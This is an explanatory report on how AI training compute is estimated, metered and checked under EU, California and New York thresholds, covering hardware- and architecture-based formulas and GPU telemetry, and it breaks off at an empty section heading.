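# Reporting AI Training Compute on Mixed Accelerators: Declared Figures, Metered Use and Independent Checks

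## How computing use is counted, and which laws depend on the count

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train an AI model. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York use this number to decide which models and developers have extra duties. It appeals to them partly because it grows with both the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from, and because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The developer usually calculates it alone, from chip counts and datasheets or from a formula, and none of the three laws requires the developer to meter the computing it uses.

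A training run can be measured by the chips requested, the chip time allocated or the operations performed. Training compute is the count of operations. Suppose a developer requests 1,200 accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The cluster has only 1,000 free, so the scheduler, the software that shares out the machines, allocates those for ten days, or 240,000 accelerator-hours. The chips spend part of that time waiting for data or for one another, and they perform about 1.08 × 10²³ operations. Another run with the same accelerator-hours could have an operation count several times higher or lower, because chips differ in speed and some software keeps them busier.

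### Operations, speeds and formats

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored with a movable decimal point. FLOP counts operations, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion FLOP/s for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

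The 312 trillion figure is the chip's peak performance, the highest speed its datasheet lists for a given number format. A number format sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, BF16 uses 16, and FP8 uses 8. BF16 keeps the range of FP32 but is less precise. Chips generally perform more operations per second in shorter formats, so the same chip can have several peaks, and a peak figure means little unless its format is stated. Heim and Koessler's figure is for a 16-bit format.

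Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer counts every operation equally, whatever its number format, so an FP8 operation adds as much to the total as an FP32 one. The American statutes cover "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU threshold mentions only floating-point operations. The difference hardly matters today, since most training runs on floating-point arithmetic, but Heim and Koessler prefer the neutral word "operations" because this could change.

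Utilisation is the share of peak performance that the chips achieve. In the run above, 1,000 A100s at full speed for ten days would have performed 2.70 × 10²³ FLOP. They performed 1.08 × 10²³, so utilisation was 40%. In monitoring software, the word sometimes means the share of time in which a chip is doing any work, which can be 100% even when the chip achieves less than half its peak performance.

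### Two ways to estimate the total

The hardware-based estimate starts from the machines. The European Commission writes it as

C = N × L × H × U

where C is training compute, N the number of accelerators, L the time in seconds, H the peak performance of one accelerator and U the utilisation. For the example run this gives 1,000 × 864,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40, or 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP. If the number of accelerators changes along the way, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. On a mixed cluster, one that contains more than one type of accelerator, H becomes an average of the different peaks, weighted by the number of chips of each type.

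N and L come from records and H from a datasheet. U is harder, because a developer that has not measured it must assume a value, and that assumption can determine whether a model reaches a threshold. In one of the Commission's worked examples, the developer of an image-generating model reported 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s. The Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50%, and arrives at roughly 10²³ FLOP, which is one of its thresholds. At 40% utilisation, the same GPU-hours would yield 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold.

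The architecture-based estimate starts from the model and needs no information about the hardware. In general form it multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For large language models of the common transformer type there is a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, which adds another four. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²), or 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP. This could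 be the model from the example run.

D counts a token every time the model reads it, so a model in the Commission's examples that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times has a D of about 10 trillion. P should be the number of *active* parameters, those used to process a given token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, and the Commission offers the shortcut only for dense models. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so using the full parameter count would inflate the total. The shortcut also leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text the model handles at once, which the Commission treats as negligible for large models.

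Anyone with the inputs for both estimates can compare them. Dividing the architecture-based total by the peak capacity of the reserved chips gives the utilisation the run must have achieved, here 1.08 over 2.70, or 40%. A result above 100% would mean that somebody had miscounted the chips, the hours or the tokens. A result of 40% doesn't prove that the inputs are right, because two wrong inputs can still produce a believable ratio.

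### Declared, metered and independently checked figures

The methods described so far all produce a declared figure, a total that the developer or operator calculates from counts, specifications and assumptions. The developer is best placed to produce one because it knows the number of parameters and tokens, and which jobs on a cluster belonged to which model.

A metered figure comes from readings taken while the hardware runs. The cluster operator holds these readings, which include the scheduler's log of who had which chips and when, and telemetry (the power, clock speed and activity that accelerators report through software). Where the developer rents its machines, the operator is a cloud provider, which also has the invoices. An invoice is good evidence of accelerator-hours but weak evidence of the number of operations performed, since the customer pays the same for an idle chip. It also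 does not show which model the chip was training.

An independently checked figure is one that someone other than the operator has tested, using evidence the operator does not solely control. Metering alone does not meet this standard, because a company that trains models in its own data centre controls both its meter readings and its estimates. An outsider could check more on a rented cluster, where the developer's token count and the cloud provider's records come from separate companies. Heim and Koessler have this arrangement in mind when they list external verifiability among the advantages of training compute, since a compute provider could confirm a customer's usage without disclosing proprietary details. Someone would still have to supply the utilisation to convert the provider's hours into operations.

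Regulators start with the least data. The European Commission expects developers to document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty of the result, and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can request technical documentation. New York's regulator may never see a count of operations. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the current text of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with their names, addresses, owners and contact persons. The statement need not include a count of operations, though the responsible office may ask for more information. The transparency report that developers must publish with each new model need not include one either. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, sensibly advises companies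 to record their "computing assumptions" in an internal memorandum on whether the law covers them.

Timing also favours declared figures. In both California and New York, the law covers a developer once it has started training a model and intends to use enough computing power to cross the threshold. The Commission's formula also covers hardware "expected to be used". At that stage there is nothing to meter, so the only available figure is a forecast.

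### The thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold, under which developers had to notify the US government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on entering office. These are the thresholds that have followed it:

| Law | Threshold | Legal effect | Method of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
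| EU AI Act, through the Commission's guidelines | More than 10²³ FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Indicates a general-purpose AI model | Developer's choice; the guidelines describe two |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, cumulative | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, and so of systemic risk | Developer's choice, as above |
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | "Frontier model" | None |
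| New York, RAISE Act (in force from 1 January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | "Frontier model" | None; the state office may make rules |

The Commission puts the Nvidia H100's peak at 989 trillion FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100s would need about 15 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and 146 days to reach 10²⁶.

The two European thresholds differ in legal force and in what they count. The 10²⁵ figure is in Article 51 of the AI Act, and the Commission can amend it. Developers of models above it must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The 10²³ figure comes from guidelines that do not bind developers, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It is a rule of thumb for identifying general-purpose models, with exceptions both ways. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech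 is not general-purpose, and one trained with less than 10²³ may be if it is capable enough. The 10²³ test counts only computation that directly updates the model's parameters, while the 10²⁵ test counts the cumulative total.

The Commission based its threshold of 10²³ FLOP on declared figures, which it used to estimate the training compute of eight unnamed models with very roughly a billion parameters each. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. For six models it used the 6 × P × D shortcut. For the other two it took GPU-hours from the developers' published descriptions and assumed 50% utilisation.

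California and New York define a frontier model in nearly the same words, as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition appears in California's SB 53, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, and in the New York State Senate text. Both states impose their heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which outsiders can check far more easily than a count of operations. Illinois joins them at the start of 2027 with SB 315, which adds independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Congress has passed no equivalent. A proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was still in dispute in early December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could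 Raise Costs* (2026).

US export controls instead measure how much computing the chips could do. A rule of November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips when the supplier knows that they will give Chinese and certain other foreign entities remote access to a large volume of computing power. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* repeats a TechCrunch calculation that this equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s. Someone can check the figure by counting the chips, and it stays the same whether they run at full speed or stand idle.

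None of the laws that count operations prescribes a single method. The Commission lets developers use any method they believe accurate to within 30%. California and New York define the threshold without explaining how to measure against it. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standard method existed. They accepted that this might be a problem for regulators, but did not think the details critical while the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. By 1 January each year from 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definition of a frontier model. It must consider how early and how simply a developer can tell whether the law applies, and aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

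## The case for documented estimates by the developer

One view is that a developer's estimate is good enough, as long as the developer documents how it was made. Accelerators cost so much that developers already track them closely. Developers can make an estimate with little effort and before training ends, and it reveals little about the model.

### What developers know, and when they know it

In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study by outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) argue that a company that pays for thousands of accelerators has good commercial reasons to know how well it uses them. They expect any major developer to keep careful records of its computing spending and efficiency. This is a reasonable inference from incentives, but the direct evidence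 is thin. AI companies publish little about their internal processes, and the study relies partly on informal conversations with their employees.

The AI Act gives developers another reason to keep records, because their technical documentation must cover computing resources, training time and energy consumption. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, favours training compute over the volume of training data as a rough indicator of capability, because developers will have to track compute anyway, for example to work out energy consumption.

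Outsiders have had few chances to judge how good these internal accounts are. According to Erben and colleagues, developers seldom report training compute, and those that do often leave out how they estimated it. Documentation is important to this view because without it a regulator would have a figure but no explanation of how the developer reached it.

Once a developer has the inputs, the calculation takes minutes, and it can start before the first accelerator does. This matters under the AI Act, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold. Erben and colleagues trace how the forecast improves as training approaches:

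- One to three months before training, the developer has a rough parameter count and knows how much data it will use.
- Two to six weeks before, it runs scaling experiments, which are small trial runs that predict how the large one will behave.
- In the last two weeks, it settles the configuration and commits the hardware.

They conclude that a developer would typically be sure, one to three weeks before the main run, that it would cross the threshold. Complete meter readings would come only after the run, which usually lasts two to six months. Breakdowns during the run need not make the forecast inaccurate. During the training of Meta's Llama 3, a GPU failed about every three hours, yet the estimated loss of utilisation was only about 1%.

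The total also reveals little about the model's design. A language model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could have 70 billion parameters and 24 trillion training tokens, or 200 billion parameters and 8.3 trillion tokens. A competitor that saw the total would learn roughly how much the developer had spent, but not how it had divided the compute between model size and training data. Developers send their notifications through the EU SEND platform, which keeps the contents confidential, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

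Erben and colleagues also doubt that the figure needs to be very exact. They argue that compute thresholds work on a scale of tenfold steps, so it would matter little if a developer estimated a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 4 × 10²⁵. This argument is persuasive for models far from a threshold but much less so for models near one.

### The Commission's method

The European Commission adopted most of this reasoning in the annex to its guidelines, document C(2025) 5045. The developer may choose any method that is, in its "best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A developer that reports 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore claiming that the true total lies between 3.5 × 10²⁴ and 6.5 × 10²⁴. The Commission allows this margin because precise totals can be hard to obtain, particularly before training is complete. In return, it expects the developer to document how it reached the figure.

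The margin applies to the whole estimate, so it must cover the combined error from the number of chips, their hours, their peak performance and their utilisation. Under this wording, the developer is the first to judge the accuracy of its own estimate. A regulator that wanted to challenge the estimate would have to start from the documented assumptions.

Developers don't need to submit a log for every chip, since they can add up totals for separate periods of the run. Suppose a developer uses 2,000 H100s for 20 days at 45% utilisation and then 4,000 for 30 days at 35%, perhaps because the larger cluster spends more time on communication between chips. With the Commission's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the two periods come to 1.54 × 10²⁴ and 3.59 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 5.13 × 10²⁴ in total. Applying a simple average utilisation of 40% to the whole run would give 5.47 × 10²⁴, about 7% too much, because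 the longer period with more chips should count for more in the average.

The annex appears to be unchanged and this method still current, although reported dates for the guidelines conflict. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reported that the Commission had issued guidelines on general-purpose models on 28 April 2026. This was probably the existing text under a wrong or later date. Elsewhere, the same update dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, describes the same threshold of 10²³ FLOP and mentions no change to the annex. The European Commission's download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the publication date as 18 July 2025 and lists no later version. Formal adoption might explain a later date, since artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) expected it to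 follow once translations into all EU languages were ready.

### The assumption in the Commission's examples

The annex contains two worked examples of the hardware-based estimate, both built on accelerator-hours that the developers had published.

The image-generating model mentioned earlier took 200,000 A100-hours, or 7.2 × 10⁸ chip-seconds. The chips could have performed 2.16 × 10²³ operations in that time at the Commission's rounded figure for peak speed. The Commission halves this to 1.08 × 10²³ and rounds it to 10²³.

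The other example is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, or 1.332 × 10⁹ chip-seconds. At 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the chips could have performed at most 1.32 × 10²⁴ operations. Half of that is 6.59 × 10²³, which the Commission gives as 6.5 × 10²³.

The halving is the assumed utilisation of 50%. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, which would change the totals as follows:

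| Utilisation | Image model, 200,000 A100-hours | Language model, 370,000 H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (peak) | 2.16 × 10²³ | 1.32 × 10²⁴ |
| 60% | 1.30 × 10²³ | 7.9 × 10²³ |
| 50% (the Commission's assumption) | 1.08 × 10²³ | 6.6 × 10²³ |
| 40% | 8.6 × 10²² | 5.3 × 10²³ |
| 20% | 4.3 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²³ |

If every other input were exact, an estimate that assumes 50% utilisation would stay within the Commission's margin as long as the true utilisation was between 35% and 65%. Much of the range that Erben and colleagues report is below 35%. At a true utilisation of 20%, the estimate would be two and a half times the true figure.

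The Commission based its estimates on what developers had chosen to publish. A developer can usually do better, because it knows how fast its own model processed the training data. But the Commission does not require developers to measure utilisation, and one that copied the 50% from the examples could say that it had followed the official method. How much confidence an estimate deserves depends largely on where its utilisation figure came from, so that assumption most needs documenting.

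### What happens without utilisation

AI developers have their own guidance on measuring training compute in an *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Erben and colleagues describe this guidance as a consensus among several leading developers. Like the Commission, the Forum accepts both the architecture-based and the hardware-based approach. It considers the architecture-based one more precise and often preferable.

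The Forum describes the hardware-based approach as multiplying the "total chip-days used" by the chip's peak operations, with no term for utilisation. For the example run of 1,000 A100s over ten days, this gives 2.70 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 2.5 times what the chips performed at 40% utilisation.

A developer that reported chip-days times peak performance as its total would overstate its compute by a factor of one divided by the utilisation, which is 5 at 20% utilisation and about 1.7 at 60%. The total would almost certainly fall outside the Commission's 30% margin, because chips would have to reach at least 70% of their peak to come within it, and that is above the usual range.

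The calculation works well as a first test, though, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests that firms start with a rough method like this to narrow down the models that need a closer look. Chips cannot exceed their true peak, so if a run's chip-days multiplied by peak performance is below a threshold, the run cannot have crossed it, provided that the developer counted all the chips and used the peak for the right number format. If the result is above the threshold, the developer has to do a better calculation. Erben and colleagues based their proposed guidance on the Forum's but included the utilisation rate in the formula.

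The Forum also accepts any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Developers may, for example, ignore the operations that normalise values between a model's layers, or the small networks that choose which parts of a mixture-of-experts model to use. This limit covers only small pieces of work that a developer leaves out of the count, while the Commission's 30% limit covers every error in the estimate, including a bad guess at utilisation. A developer could therefore meet the Forum's limit and still declare a total 2.5 times too high.

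For Llama 3.1 405B, the 6 × P × D shortcut gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Erben and colleagues cite a more detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10²⁵. They put the difference at about 6% and recommend the shortcut for most purposes. The shortcut leaves out more of the work when the training texts are longer. Meta trained the model mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000 tokens. The difference would narrowly fail the Forum's test, but it is small compared with the uncertainty in an assumed utilisation.

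### Comparing estimates for 23 models

If developers are to choose their own method, it matters how much the results differ between methods. Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and architecture-based estimates for 23 models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. The models came from the database of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, and were closely correlated across models (R² = 0.897).

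An average gap of a factor of 1.4 is compatible with the Commission's margin. If one method gives 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the other 7 × 10²⁴, a true total of 6 × 10²⁴ would be within 30% of both. Once the larger estimate is more than about 1.86 times the smaller, no true total can be within 30% of both. The standard deviation suggests that such gaps are not rare, since a gap one standard deviation above the average is a factor of 2.1. Erben and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the methods differed by a factor of two at most. For some models, then, at least one of two well-accepted methods would miss the true total by more than 30%, and comparing the estimates alone would not show which.

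A high R² also does not show that either estimate is correct. If both methods overstated every total by half, they would correlate just as well. The sample leaves out the developers that disclosed too little, and a regulator may most want to check those developers' figures.

Erben and colleagues nevertheless propose that developers report both estimates, and that regulators compare the geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates' product) with the threshold. For estimates of 5 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁴, the geometric mean is 5.9 × 10²⁴, which is about 1.18 times the lower estimate. The higher estimate is larger than the mean by the same ratio, which makes the geometric mean suitable for errors that multiply.

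The annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean instead, apparently by mistake. When the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the choice hardly matters, since the geometric mean is 1.18 times the lower estimate and the harmonic mean is 1.17 times. When they differ by a factor of ten, the geometric mean is 3.2 times the lower estimate and the harmonic mean only 1.8 times, so a regulator would have to specify which mean to use. An average improves on a single estimate only if the errors partly cancel out. If one estimate is right and the other wrong, the average is less accurate than the right one. The more useful part of the proposal may be that a large gap would prompt the regulator to ask why the estimates differ.

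The Commission did not adopt dual reporting, and the study does not represent its position.

### Why the study prefers the hardware-based estimate

Erben and colleagues want both estimates but recommend the hardware-based one as the main basis for regulation. The Forum leans towards the other estimate, and they disagree because they have different users in mind. A developer that wants an accurate figure for itself already knows its parameters and tokens, but a regulator needs a figure it can check without demanding that confidential information. With public information about a company's data centres, or a cloud provider's cooperation, the regulator can at least check whether the claimed chips and hours are plausible. Utilisation may be confidential too, but developers usually regard it as less sensitive than a model's architecture or the size of its dataset.

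The hardware-based estimate is also simpler to apply to unusual training methods. Some models, for example, learn partly by generating many possible answers or moves and training on the best of them. The developer can count the chips used across all stages of this process instead of finding a suitable formula for each stage, as the architecture-based method requires.

That simplicity is a problem when a law counts some kinds of work and not others. If several processes share a chip, a developer cannot easily tell from its utilisation how many operations each one performed. The developer might have to run the work it must report on separate machines, which could slow the training. It also cannot count operations on chips it cannot access, such as those running another company's model that it uses over the internet. If a chip runs jobs in different number formats, Erben and colleagues suggest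 using the peak rate for the shortest format, and accept that this may overstate the total. The architecture-based method makes it easier to divide the work because the developer can calculate each stage separately.

### When two estimates agree and are both wrong

A serious objection to dual reporting is that both estimates come from the same developer, so one mistake can affect both. The example run used 240,000 accelerator-hours and 6 trillion tokens. If the developer forgets to include the last fifth of the training, it counts only 192,000 hours and 4.8 trillion tokens. Both methods then give 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is 20% too low.

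The estimates can also agree because one is a copy of the other. Developers commonly derive utilisation from the rate at which a model processes tokens. In the simplest case, over a whole run, they divide the architecture-based total by the peak capacity of the chips:

U = (6 × P × D) ÷ (N × L × H)

If the developer puts this U into the hardware formula, N, L and H cancel out, leaving 6 × P × D. The hardware-based estimate is then the same as the architecture-based one, so any mistake in the parameter or token count appears in both. This may explain some of the agreement among the 23 models, if their developers calculated utilisation from tokens. Using an assumed utilisation avoids this circularity, but the hardware-based estimate is then only as accurate as the assumption.

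Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators treat an implausibly large gap between a developer's two estimates, of more than a factor of ten, as evidence that the developer has broken the rules. A developer could stay below that threshold and still understate its total considerably. If one estimate were correct and the other were a ninth of the true figure, their geometric mean would be a third of the true figure. Smaller gaps could still lead to questions, but honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a regulator would struggle to prove dishonesty from the gap alone.

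They answer the objection by proposing that developers keep the records behind their figures. These would include the cluster specifications for each phase of training, measured utilisation, the duration, the parameter counts and the method of calculation. A regulator could then repeat the arithmetic and look for a missing phase or a peak throughput figure taken from the wrong number format. It could also make its own estimate from the energy consumed. A developer that wanted to misreport its compute would have to keep all these records consistent with one another.

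Developers may well be asked for their records. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. But the detail it can expect about compute is limited in practice. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept the average number of GPUs at work, the average utilisation and the total running time in place of individual logs. This simplification is sensible, but it reduces the most uncertain input to a single number supplied by the developer.

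They also propose comparing the declared total with what the model can do. Language models trained with more compute are generally better at predicting text, and how well they predict text helps to predict their average performance across many tests. A model that did unusually well for its declared compute would warrant investigation. Outsiders can test the model themselves, so the developer does not fully control the evidence, but the comparison is imprecise. On one test of mathematical reasoning, a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% after additional training that used only about 2% of the original compute. A regulator that inferred compute from that score could suspect an honest developer of hiding a much larger run. Better data and more efficient methods can also raise scores without a matching increase in compute, so unusually good results justify asking questions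 but cannot establish how many operations took place.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that cross-checking a developer's figures in these ways would not reliably expose fraud. The regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to verify the figures directly.

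## The case for metering actual use

Accelerators contain counters that record how much of the time their arithmetic units are working. Supporters of metering want to take utilisation from these counters because it varies too much between runs to be assumed. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, examined 608 training jobs that one research group ran on Nvidia H100s over two weeks in 2025. Utilisation averaged about 25%, but jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 35% and jobs on 1,536 GPUs only 12%. A developer that assumed 50%, as the European Commission does in its examples, would have reported about twice the true total for the average job and about four times the true total for the 1,536-GPU jobs. Utilisation probably varies less among models near the legal thresholds, because a company that spends months on one very large run has more reason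 to tune it than this research group had.

### From better measurement to compute accounts

By 2020, AI researchers were calling for more precise measurement of compute. They complained that developers had no standard way to make checkable claims about their hardware use, and that mixed number formats, mixed hardware and reused models made reports hard to compare. They wanted at least one AI company to account for the computing in a single project in great detail, and then to report whether others could do the same. With such an account, an auditor who saw that a company had much more computing power than it reported using on a project could ask what the rest was used for. But the researchers did not want to make comprehensive accounts compulsory, because such accounts would cost money and it was unclear how well they would work.

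*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed compute accounting, in which a cloud provider estimates how many operations a customer's work used on its cluster. Providers already measure use to bill for it. Few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, so a provider would have to look closely at only a few accounts.

Heim and colleagues distinguish between a theoretical and an empirical compute budget. The theoretical budget is the computation a customer's chips could have performed in the time the customer had them, and the provider can calculate it from billing records. The empirical budget comes from measurements of the hardware while it runs.

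They give the example of about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation, which they consider roughly enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. At the peak speed that the Commission uses, these chips could perform at most 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. For the same bill, they would perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations at 34% utilisation, which is well above the American thresholds, or 9.2 × 10²⁵ at 20%, which is just below.

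Heim and colleagues describe the theoretical budget as an upper limit on a customer's compute, but this is true only if the provider calculates it from the full peak speed. Their formula multiplies the peak by an assumed average utilisation, so an unusually efficient customer could exceed the result. They also describe the empirical budget as an upper limit, because some of the operations it counts may not have been part of the training run.

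According to interviews with six cloud providers and the privacy policies of several, providers already collect billing data and, for whole clusters, power consumption and network traffic. Some also record how busy each accelerator's cores are. They do not normally inspect customers' code or data, and compute accounting would not require them to.

### What the readings show

A GPU contains many streaming multiprocessors, small processors that work in parallel. Each has general-purpose arithmetic units and also tensor cores, circuits that multiply blocks of numbers. Tensor cores do nearly all the arithmetic in AI training. On an H100, the tensor cores of one multiprocessor can perform 4,096 operations per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, while its general-purpose units can perform 256 on 32-bit numbers.

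Operators can choose between several readings:

| Reading | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Busy time | Share of time in which at least one program is running on the GPU | How much of the GPU the program uses |
| Multiprocessor activity | Share of time in which a multiprocessor has work in progress, averaged over all of them | Whether that work is calculating or waiting for data |
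| Tensor-core activity | Share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are active | Clock speed, number format and arithmetic outside the tensor cores |
| Power | Electricity that the chip draws | Whether the energy went into arithmetic or into moving data |

Nvidia's standard monitoring command, nvidia-smi, commonly displays busy time as "GPU utilization". *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) explains that this figure does not show how well a program uses the chip. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) point out in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* that a job using just one of an A100's 108 multiprocessors could still show 100% utilisation. They demonstrated the problem by running an endless loop on different numbers of multiprocessors for 20 seconds at a time. With one multiprocessor running, less than 1% of the chip is in use, so multiplying the nvidia-smi reading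 by the chip's peak performance would overstate the operations more than a hundredfold.

Large training runs spread their work over the whole chip, so the error is usually much smaller than this, but it can still be considerable. *AIMeter* (2025), which presents a tool for measuring the energy use of AI, describes one workload in which busy time averaged 64%, multiprocessor activity 60% and tensor-core activity 20%. An operator that used busy time as its utilisation figure would have reported about three times as many operations as one that used tensor-core activity.

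The last two readings differ partly because a multiprocessor counts as active while its work waits for data from memory. Nvidia advises in its documentation page *Profiling* that multiprocessor activity of at least 80% is necessary for effective use of a GPU but does not guarantee it.

Power measurements are useful when the operator cannot read the counters. Reading them requires administrator rights on the machine, which a cloud provider may have given to its customer. The provider can still measure the machine's electricity use from outside. A working chip draws far more power than an idle one, but Heim and colleagues warn that power does not rise in proportion to performance, so an operator would have to calibrate the relationship for each type of chip.

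The operator also has to know exactly which reading it has. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) reports that, since the H100's generation, nvidia-smi has also been able to display multiprocessor and tensor-core readings. "The nvidia-smi figure" could therefore mean several things. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) tested these newer readings in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* and found that multiprocessor activity sometimes exceeded busy time, contrary to their expectation. Other manufacturers have their own counters. AMD's *List of Available Metrics* includes the percentage use of the graphics engine and a running total of energy consumed. A cluster with both NVIDIA and AMD chips would need a separate method for each.

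### From the scheduler's log to a total

To meter a training run, the operator has to find out which chips it used, read their counters, average the readings and convert the result into operations.

The scheduler's log records which job was assigned which chips and when. The monitor that Sheinberg and colleagues built at Princeton University queries the scheduler about once an hour and stores the results in the same database as the GPU readings, so the operator can match each reading to a job. The operator still needs the developer to say which jobs belonged to which model.

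The operator takes readings with software such as Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which samples once a second by default and can sample up to ten times a second. The software averages tensor-core activity over the whole interval, so a longer interval still captures short bursts of work. But it records clock speed at a single instant, and the speed can change many times between readings. Pedersen and colleagues saw it vary between 1,201 and 1,558 MHz on an H100 running one steady task.

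These changes largely cancel out over a long run. Pedersen and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on a newer Nvidia chip, the GB200, for 50 minutes and compared readings taken every second with those taken every 30 seconds. In 95% of cases, the longer interval changed the estimated utilisation by no more than about 0.2 percentage points. They advise against intervals longer than 30 seconds, because DCGM averages tensor-core activity over 30 seconds at most.

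Much finer sampling also uses few computing resources. Sheinberg and colleagues sampled 319 GPUs in 89 machines every 100 milliseconds. On a machine with four GPUs, their monitor used about 0.9% of one CPU core and stored about 1.5 gigabytes a day, with a negligible effect on the GPUs. They sampled this often to find brief gaps in which a second job could use a GPU, and they found a great deal of unused capacity. An operator that only wants the total for a training run can sample far less often.

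The operator then averages the readings over all the chips and the whole run. Engineers must pause DCGM's collection to use Nvidia's more detailed profiling tools, which leaves the affected readings blank. On some GPUs, DCGM cannot read every counter at once, so it switches between them and can return zeros if the operator samples too often. An operator that mistook these blanks and zeros for idle time would report too few operations.

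Finally, the operator converts tensor-core activity into utilisation. The datasheet's peak assumes that the chip runs at its maximum clock speed, but chips slow down to limit heat and power. Pedersen and colleagues therefore use

U = tensor-core activity × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

and the operator can put this U into the Commission's formula, N × L × H × U. Suppose that 1,000 H100s run for ten days with average tensor-core activity of 50% and a clock speed of 1,352 MHz, which was the average in the steady task above. The maximum for the H100's tensor cores is 1,830 MHz, so utilisation is 37% and the total is 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Without the correction for clock speed, the total would be 4.3 × 10²³, or 35% too high. In an example from Nvidia's documentation, an A100 has tensor-core activity of 93% but performs about 253 trillion operations per second, only 81% of its peak. A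 reduced clock speed would explain the difference.

This conversion can be inaccurate for runs that mix number formats. The tensor-core counter records active cycles whatever the format, but an H100 performs twice as many FP8 operations per cycle as BF16 operations. If half of a run's operations were in each format, the correct peak would be 1,319 trillion FLOP/s, the harmonic mean of the two formats' peaks. An operator that assumed BF16 throughout would count 25% too few operations. One that assumed FP8 throughout would count 50% too many, which is outside the Commission's margin. The operator would normally have to ask the developer what share of the operations used each format.

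### How metered figures compare with declared ones

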